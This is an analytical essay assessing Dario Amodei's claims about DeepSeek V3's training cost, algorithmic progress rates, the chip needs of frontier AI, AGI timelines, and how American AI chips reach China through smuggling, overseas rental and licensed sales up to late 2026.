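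| 10x | Anson Ho of Epoch AI, 2026 | 11x to 20x | $63 million to $112 million |

At 1.68x a year, the expected saving is about 3x, and V3 cost less than the trend predicts if Sonnet cost $20 million or more. At 10x a year, V3 cost much more than the trend predicts, unless Sonnet cost much more than Amodei implied. Amodei thought the rate had probably "sped up significantly" since 2020, and said the 1.68x figure left out gains from hardware and from running models more efficiently on it.

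### How fast training gets cheaper

Amodei's 4x is close to the most widely cited estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives yearly gains of about 3x from algorithms, based on Epoch AI's 2024 study, and 1.3x in the computing power a dollar buys, which multiply to 3.9x. For V3, 3x may be the fairer rate, because DeepSeek used chips it could legally buy only until late 2023 and so gained little from newer hardware.

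*The Price of Progress* (2025) measured what it costs to run models on standard tests and found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It then restricted the data to open models to remove the effects of competition, divided out cheaper hardware, and estimated the gain from algorithms at around 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* converts this figure, Epoch's and Amodei's into the time it takes for costs to halve, which comes to 7½ months for *The Price of Progress*, 8 for Epoch and 6 for Amodei. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the three measure different things. Epoch tracked training compute, *The Price of Progress* tracked the price of use, and Amodei was guessing at a total that included hardware.

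Several later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, so that even models with no tests in common could be compared. It then estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell. The main method gave 6x a year, with results from 2x to 50x for different families of models, and two other methods gave central estimates of 10x and 20x.

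Anson Ho, the lead researcher on that paper, reviewed the literature in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. He included gains from post-training, which most earlier studies captured poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more conservative 2x to 6x, based on a 2024 study.

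The high-end estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It looks only at the models that had reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and it depends on subjective weights for the different levels. But it measures something close to what DeepSeek did, which was to reach a level that others had already reached. A company in that position can learn from published methods and the outputs of existing models. If catching up really takes 60 times less compute each year, V3 was not cheap for its time.

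At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a gain of only about 1.6x a year with data and model size held constant. This is close to the 1.68x from 2020, but it deliberately excludes improvements in data, which Ho thinks account for much of the progress.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) offers one explanation for the disagreement. Epoch's 2024 study had implied that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The MIT team removed many of the known improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, these improvements cut the compute needed by less than 10x. Most of the remaining gain seemed to come from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing a model's size against the amount of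 training data. The savings from the transformer grow with the amount of compute. In one comparison, its advantage over the older design rose from about 8x to 29x when the researchers set a higher performance target.

Gundlach and colleagues experimented on very small models and extrapolated a long way to the scale of real ones. If they are right, though, the historical trend is a poor guide to the difference between Sonnet and V3. The two big changes came years before either model, so V3 had to get its savings from other sources, such as better data and mixture of experts. They use an estimate of 2x, from earlier research, for the saving from mixture of experts in general. A saving of about 5x within a year would then be more impressive than "on trend" implies.

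More recent data suggest that progress has since sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes figures that OpenAI published on 13 of its models. The models' error in predicting text from OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Both more compute and better methods can reduce this error, so the finding can't be converted into an annual fall in cost. It is a reason not to project Amodei's 4x forward from 2025 with much confidence, but it has no bearing on whether V3 was on trend in 2024.

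### Was V3 really worse than Sonnet?

Amodei's factor of 2 for quality matters as much as his rate of 4x a year. Without that factor, the rate implies a training cost only 3 to 4 times lower, and V3 beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $22 million. He introduced the factor with "let's say" and called it generous to DeepSeek, but he gave no calculation for it.

Thomas Wolf objected to this in *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open AI models, so Wolf had an interest in DeepSeek's reputation, much as Amodei had one in Anthropic's. Wolf complained that Amodei relied mostly on unpublished internal tests from Anthropic, and that he went from saying V3 was close to the best models to concluding that it was generally worse by a factor of two. He also thought it unfair to compare DeepSeek's published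 figure of $6 million with a "vague" one from Anthropic.

Both complaints are sound. DeepSeek published its chip-hours, the price it assumed for them and a detailed account of its methods, while Amodei asked readers to trust him on Sonnet's cost and on much of the evidence about quality. But Wolf exaggerated Amodei's view in saying he believed closed companies had discovered all of DeepSeek's improvements long ago. Amodei said some might be new to American companies, which he predicted would soon achieve similar savings through their own work.

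Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face, argued that the one Amodei praised for coding was the October version. His dates for Sonnet's training, however, fit the June version better. If he combined the age of one with the quality of the other, he made V3 look both later and weaker than a consistent comparison would. On Ho and colleagues' scale of ability, the June version scores 1.81 and the October version 1.97, while the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. The difference between the two versions therefore equals three or four months of progress at the frontier.

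In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better on competitive programming than every other model compared, and better on mathematics than every one without long step-by-step reasoning. It was slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on practical software engineering and behind both Sonnet and GPT-4o on factual knowledge in English. DeepSeek described this performance as "comparable". The results support Amodei's remark that Sonnet was better at real-world coding. They do not establish an overall gap of 2x, and a single factor cannot describe two models with such different strengths. Amodei acknowledged this when he called the scaling-curve numbers "a crude average".

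Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted the industry's claims about language models, attacked much of the essay but accepted the main point. In *AI Geopolitics debate!*, he agreed that American companies would have reached the same savings before long, though he found it embarrassing for them that a smaller foreign company achieved them first. CSIS, which does not share Anthropic's commercial interest, also concluded that V3's cost and performance continued existing trends, and that the surprise was that a Chinese company had achieved them.

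The $5.6 million is therefore credible as the price of V3's final training run, but comparing it with the billions that American companies spend was a mistake, because DeepSeek's own chips and servers probably cost more than a billion dollars. Whether V3 was exactly on trend will remain unproven unless Anthropic discloses what Sonnet cost, but the answer makes little difference. If Sonnet cost $45 million and V3 was equally good, DeepSeek beat Amodei's trend by a factor of two, which at 4x a year is six months of progress. That would be impressive engineering, but too small an error to undermine Amodei's estimate that millions of chips are needed. DeepSeek would have had to beat the trend by a factor of 40 to reduce a requirement of two million chips to the 50,000 it reportedly had, and V3's costs give no evidence that it did.

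## Whether powerful AI needs millions of chips, and how soon

Amodei thought companies would buy more chips if they could train the same model with fewer. Investors reasoned in January 2025 that companies might buy fewer.

In Amodei's hypothetical example, a model trained for $100 million solves 60% of a set of coding tasks, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. If engineers then find a way to get twice as much out of the same compute, the company can match the 60% result for $50 million, or it can still spend $100 million, get what $200 million used to buy, and solve about 66%. Amodei expects companies to spend the full $100 million.

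Economists call a similar pattern the Jevons paradox. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power found so many new uses. The effect depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor *g*, the price of training falls by the same factor, and each 1% fall in price raises the amount of training that companies want by about *e* percent. The number of chips they need then changes by a factor of

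*g*^(*e* − 1)

If efficiency doubles, the number of chips falls by 29% if *e* is 0.5, stays the same if *e* is 1, and rises by 41% if *e* is 1.5. Only the last case is a Jevons paradox. Amodei writes that companies train smarter models "for the same huge cost", which means that *e* is 1 and demand for chips does not change. He also writes that efficiency gains typically cause companies "to spend more, not less", which requires *e* to be above 1. The first claim is enough for his argument, which requires only that efficiency gains do not reduce the leading companies' need for chips.

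Even the first claim fails if customers are satisfied with the models they have, because further efficiency gains then only reduce the number of chips needed. It also fails if companies run out of money, a limit Amodei mentions, or lack something else they need for a bigger training run, such as data or time.

### What companies did with the savings

OpenAI ran into that last limit in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. New reinforcement learning methods had achieved the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while later training still costs $2 million. OpenAI did not immediately put the savings into a bigger run because it had too little suitable data and, under pressure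 from competitors, too little time for experiments. Its total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider slowdown in the growth of training compute. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Epoch correctly predicted that the slowdown would end and that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, in its largest training run so far. By comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online next.

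*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. These totals include buildings and some spending unrelated to AI, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

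Efficiency gains may not have caused the higher spending, since companies would probably have bought more chips anyway as hundreds of millions of people started using AI. But the glut that investors feared did not happen. The price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In October Microsoft's chief financial officer said the company still had "demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026).

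Money may soon become the limit. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year to about $62 billion, and every company except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. AI developers also depend on outside funding. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, against revenue of $4.5 billion, though Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

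The leading developers have also grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that once the leaders can no longer increase their share, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level already near $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Amodei's premise about reinvestment therefore has good support up to the end of 2026, but much less for the years around 2030.

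### How many chips American companies have

Amodei wrote that several American companies would "definitely" have millions of chips in 2026 or 2027. A simple count would be misleading because newer chips are much faster, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), for example, counts Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s.

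Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
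| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

A year earlier, OpenAI had only about 386,000. Even that was nearly eight times DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips, many of which were much weaker than an H100. Amodei's January 2025 figure of a "factor of two or three" therefore seems to have greatly understated the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI.

At the end of 2025, about three or four companies had a million H100-equivalents, and probably none had many more than two million. Epoch expected OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their computing capacity about fourfold again in 2026, to roughly 7 million and 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Amodei's forecast about American companies seems likely to prove correct, including his figure of "tens of billions of dollars".

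However, he compares individual US companies with China as a whole when he asks who will have millions of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is about a million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips or those that Chinese companies rent abroad. If two million chips across a whole country are enough, China was already about halfway there, but it was much further away if a single company needs that many, because China's chips are divided among many companies.

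### What the chips are for

A leading AI company uses chips to run preliminary experiments, train its final models, and serve users. It matters which of these uses requires millions of chips.

No final training run has needed millions of chips so far. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia Blackwell chips equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s, counting each Blackwell as about two and a half H100s, by Epoch AI's measure. A company with a quarter of the chips could do the same run by training for about four times as long. Epoch puts the practical limit on a run at about nine months, because a company that trained for longer would miss out on better chips and methods that arrived in the meantime. Frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and should reach this limit around 2027. After that, companies will need more or faster chips to keep increasing the compute in a run, so the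 number of chips per run may rise faster than it has.

Experiments and other development work take much more compute than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that the final runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went to testing ideas, generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock market filings disclosed their spending.

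These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much compute a company needs for research. Suppose a run uses 250,000 H100-equivalents for four months and accounts for a tenth of the company's research compute for the year. The company then needs about 830,000 H100-equivalents for research year-round. OpenAI probably had about that many for research at the end of 2025, since it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users that year.

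A company that follows others might need far fewer chips, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. Denain and Wu expected such companies to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax did but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation is right. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed the need for experiments.

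The number of chips needed to serve users depends on how many copies of a model a country wants to run. In June 2026 Amodei imagined a "virtual country" of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million of them developing weapons and another 10 million working on military strategy. A million chips would each have to run 100 copies at once, and 50,000 chips would each have to run 2,000.

"Millions of chips" is a reasonable estimate of what a company needs to develop powerful AI first and run a great deal of it. The estimate is probably too high for a company that only wants to train such a model after others have shown how. China might still get powerful AI without millions of chips, but later and in smaller amounts. This supports the weaker case for export controls, that they delay China's AI and limit how much of it China can run, better than it supports the forecast of a unipolar world.

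Having the chips is also not enough. Meta's AI lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch described Meta as still trying to catch up. xAI agreed to rent one of its two main data centers to Anthropic.

### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted Amodei's account of DeepSeek's costs but rejected the threshold of millions of chips, writing that nobody knows whether powerful AI needs that many. He noted that a human thinks on about 20 watts and suggested that, with the right software, "hundreds or even dozens" of chips might be enough.

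The brain shows that intelligence can run on very little power, about 20 watts. But it is weak evidence of how soon engineers could build anything so efficient, or how much computing they would use looking for the method. The 20 watts don't include the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain.

Anthropic usually replies that better methods and more chips work together. Its *2028* paper calls algorithmic improvements "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", and adds that finding them takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI argues that companies with many chips can also adopt the methods of companies with few, especially if those companies publish their models. For example, if a Chinese company found a way to do ten times more with its chips, American companies could soon do the same.

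This is a good answer to the question of who will be ahead, but it does not answer Marcus, who questions whether the threshold exists at all. If a few hundred chips were enough for powerful AI, American companies would have much more of it and probably better versions, but China would have it too, and the world would be bipolar in Amodei's terms.

The reply also depends on a new method working on large models as soon as it works on small ones. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 suggests that extending a method to large models can take a year or more, during which a company with few chips can come unusually close to the leaders. Amodei described R1 as a product of such a period, which he called a "crossover point".

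So far the evidence is against Marcus's numbers. OpenAI's largest training run produced the model that was its most capable at release, and even DeepSeek, which is good at saving compute, needed thousands of chips. His view is more plausible in the long run, because the number of chips needed for any fixed level of ability keeps falling, so how many chips powerful AI needs depends on when it is built.

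### The forecast of 2026 or 2027

Marcus called Amodei's dates "made up" and offered him a $100,000 bet that AI smarter than almost all humans would not exist by the end of 2027. He proposed settling it by criteria he had worked out earlier with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI, complains more generally in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that he has consistently heard since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away. He compares this forecast to a basketball player who was "always two years away from being two years away". He also accuses Anthropic of quietly moving its date from 2026, in Amodei's essay, to 2028, in the *2028* paper.

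The paper does not support that accusation. It describes the world in 2028, "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived". That wording is consistent with the original forecast, because it includes systems that arrive in 2027.

Ding could have made a better case from Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The middle of his forecast had moved from about the start of 2027 to about the end of that year, a delay of about a year in the seventeen months since his first essay. That delay is much smaller than Ding's joke implies, and the two forecasts still overlap in the second half of 2027.

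What AI can already do is better evidence than the history of failed predictions, though that history is a reason for caution. As of December 2026, the best models outperform almost everyone at mathematics and many kinds of programming. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and that it has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system can work out unfamiliar tasks without instructions. Amodei wrote in June that AI already produced most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks on its own. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

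Some people in the industry say artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already been achieved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had achieved it, but he left users to decide whether the model qualified. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had declared for the second time in 2026 that AGI had arrived. Both men have products to sell, and AGI has no agreed definition.

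Amodei set a demanding standard of AI that is smarter than almost all humans at "almost all things". AI is unusually easy to train in mathematics, programming and computer security because a computer can often check the answer, but much other work has no such check. Ding cites an OpenAI project in which AI wrote all the code for a software product, but the engineers at one stage spent every Friday cleaning up poor-quality output. The models have improved since then, but Axios still described Astra as moving "closer to" doing complex professional work on its own.

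Amodei's forecast therefore still has almost 13 months to come true. He may be wrong by a year or two, but his dates no longer look made up, and Marcus's side of the bet is much riskier than when he offered it. If Ding is right that AI will take ten years or more to affect national power, the long-term drawbacks of the controls will matter more, even if the technology arrives when Amodei predicts.

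## How American chips reach Chinese companies despite the controls

Amodei guessed that smugglers would struggle to hide $10 billion of trade or to move a million chips. As of December 2026, there is enough evidence to test that guess. Apart from smuggling, Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries and buy some with the US government's permission.

### Smuggling

Most of the large schemes that investigators have described begin with an ordinary sale. A company in Southeast Asia orders servers from an American manufacturer, supposedly for its own data center, and brokers then send them on to China. Reselling them inside China breaks no Chinese law, so dealers advertise them. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stocks implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in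 December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

The largest criminal case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department indicted several employees and arrested an executive. It accuses the employees of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that could not have stored or used most of them, and of working with brokers who sent them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, all from April and May 2025, but alleges that most of the front company's orders went there.

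The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is weaker. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI says it is possible that none did. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

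These two cases make up about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions for 2024 and 2025. The list covers about 157,000 chips, worth roughly $5 billion. Smaller operations leave few traces. Using Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data, C4ADS could document only 56 restricted chips bought by universities and research institutes over six months, and 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth $13.4 million.

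To estimate total smuggling from known cases, Epoch AI had to guess how much went undetected. It discounted the allegations for error, then assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the trade, with 10% to 80% plausible. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. As a check, it made a separate estimate from the Chinese side, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined median was 660,000.

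| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 | About 100,000 |
| ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 |

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for estimating resales. The ranges are also very wide. Epoch AI's runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and at the high end, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

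Epoch AI did not convert its total into dollars, but its list of cases allows a rough conversion. H100s in the list cost about $25,000 each, and the Supermicro chips about $31,000. At those prices, its central estimate comes to about $4 billion of smuggled chips in 2024 and nearly $9 billion in 2025. Smuggling may therefore have come close to Amodei's $10 billion a year within months of the essay.

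### The trade statistics for 2026

SemiAnalysis, the source of the estimate of DeepSeek's 50,000 chips, has also published a larger figure. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. They said at least $11 billion of this trade is visible in public statistics for 2026 alone.

Their method relies on a difference in how customs offices record trade. Suppose a server made in Taiwan goes to Malaysia and then to China. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, because it counts where goods are sent, but China records an import from Taiwan, because it counts where goods were made. Goods routed through a third country therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China reports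 importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

Shipping servers to China through another country isn't in itself illegal, though. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may ship to China, and these create the same kind of gap. Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices as well. Servers traded through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far above the price of an ordinary server. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than for servers going to the US, where AI companies buy enormous numbers of them.

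The price evidence is the strongest part of the case, but Nanos and colleagues go too far when they call the public data "infallible". The average price is accurate only if customs officers recorded the number of units correctly, and it does not show how much of the total came from AI servers. Some of the chips may have been licensed, since the US approved certain sales to China in 2026. SemiAnalysis also benefits from interest in the subject because it sells subscriptions to the databases behind these charts. Part of its evidence comes from private sources that outsiders cannot check.

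Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI describes the gap as "consistent with" about $3 billion of smuggled chips. This comparison covers only trade with Malaysia and ends before the jump in 2026, so it supports the method more than it supports the $11 billion figure.

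A modern AI chip needs roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would supply between 750,000 and 1 million chips. If the mix of older and newer chips matches Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, they would be equivalent to 1.3 to 1.7 million H100s.

Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled through 2025 provides a partial check on SemiAnalysis's total. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, $11 billion would buy another 320,000 to 350,000 chips in 2026, for a total of about 800,000. That falls within the range of chip counts corresponding to 1.5 gigawatts. The check is not fully independent because the $11 billion is SemiAnalysis's own number, but the firm's total no longer looks like an outlier.

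Amodei's guess about quantities was therefore probably wrong. Smugglers seem to have moved about $10 billion of chips in a year, and close to a million chips in three years. The physical difficulty he mentioned is not much of an obstacle, because a million chips fit in 125,000 eight-chip servers, which can travel as ordinary freight.

He was closer to the truth about whether such a large trade could be hidden. Analysts can see it in published customs data, and prosecutors and journalists have traced billions of dollars of it. But he assumed that a trade too large to hide could not continue, and it continued for at least two years.

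### Enforcement and Nvidia

Amodei had written about "well-enforced" controls, but enforcement was slow. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, and the Justice Department later took over the case. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

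Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month amid scrutiny of ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. He also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek.

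The scandal changed suppliers' behavior in ways that years of rules had not. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean business newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. This is the best evidence so far for Amodei's view that strict enforcement could keep smuggling small, because it suggests that a few American suppliers could halt much of the trade within weeks. It is too early to know whether smugglers will move to other countries. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of re-exported chips is the US itself, and a ban on shipments to Malaysia would not affect those chips.

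### Renting chips abroad

The controls also cover chips that a Chinese company buys for a data center abroad, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reminded exporters in June. But until November 2026, the company could rent the same chips from a foreign owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

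In one case reported by the Wall Street Journal and summarized by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home.

A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips abroad can easily copy it home. V3's 671 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, take up about 671 gigabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. This limits what the US would gain by cutting off rented chips, which Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 it could do instantly. A cutoff would stop further training and reduce the number of users the company could serve, but the company would keep every model it had already trained.

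The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. Megaspeed, for example, served Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, so even the chips it could account for added to the computing power available to China.

The largest unknown in this subject is how much computing power Chinese companies rent, which the cloud companies do not publish. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of about 9 million. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million sold since 2022, so the upper bound would mean that Chinese customers used more than half of their capacity, which is hard to believe when American developers are short of chips. Even the lower bound is as large as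 Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. This arrangement is unusual and is consistent with Bessent's complaints about Commerce.

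The rule restricts the chips and does not declare renting to be an export. Anyone who ships advanced chips to an overseas data center, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a license if they know that the data center will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center that already has the chips also needs a license if it later takes on such customers.

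The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips with similar processing power, which would have been well over the threshold.

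Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will decide applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion likely. US-headquartered companies don't need a license for these five countries if their shipments meet reporting conditions.

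Some operators have taken the rule seriously. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centers with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have put related loans on hold. But there are several ways around it:

- The threshold applies to one data center or to several that work as a unit. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run finished models for users.
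- The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that people see online. The same chips can train language models, and an inspector would have to examine the work itself to tell the difference.
- It covers overseas data centers only. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the US and use them from abroad.

Congress could close the last gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips through the cloud, including chips in the US. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become law.

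### Sales with a license

China was already buying American chips in large numbers when Amodei called for a ban on the H20. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts legal deliveries in 2024 at about a million Nvidia chips, mostly H800s and H20s. If any AI chip counts, China was close to having "millions" before Amodei's essay appeared. His argument only makes sense if he meant millions of chips as good as those American companies use.

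China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between 2024 and April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as only 220,000 H100-equivalents, which is around 1.5 million actual chips, since an H20 does about 15% as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. This conversion understates how useful H20s are for running trained models.

The ban Amodei wanted took effect in April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require a license for H20 exports to China, and lasted about three months. Wu and Olcott (2025), in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, reported for the Financial Times that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced processors reached China in that time. The B200, a far better chip than the H20, was the most widely available on the black market. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the computing power that legal H20 sales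 had supplied each quarter. Smugglers would have brought in some of these chips even without the ban, so it probably reduced China's supply, but by less than the lost H20 sales.

Washington lifted its restriction on H20 sales in July 2025. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, so for a time the Chinese government was limiting sales that Amodei had asked the American government to block. Epoch AI notes that sales did not resume.

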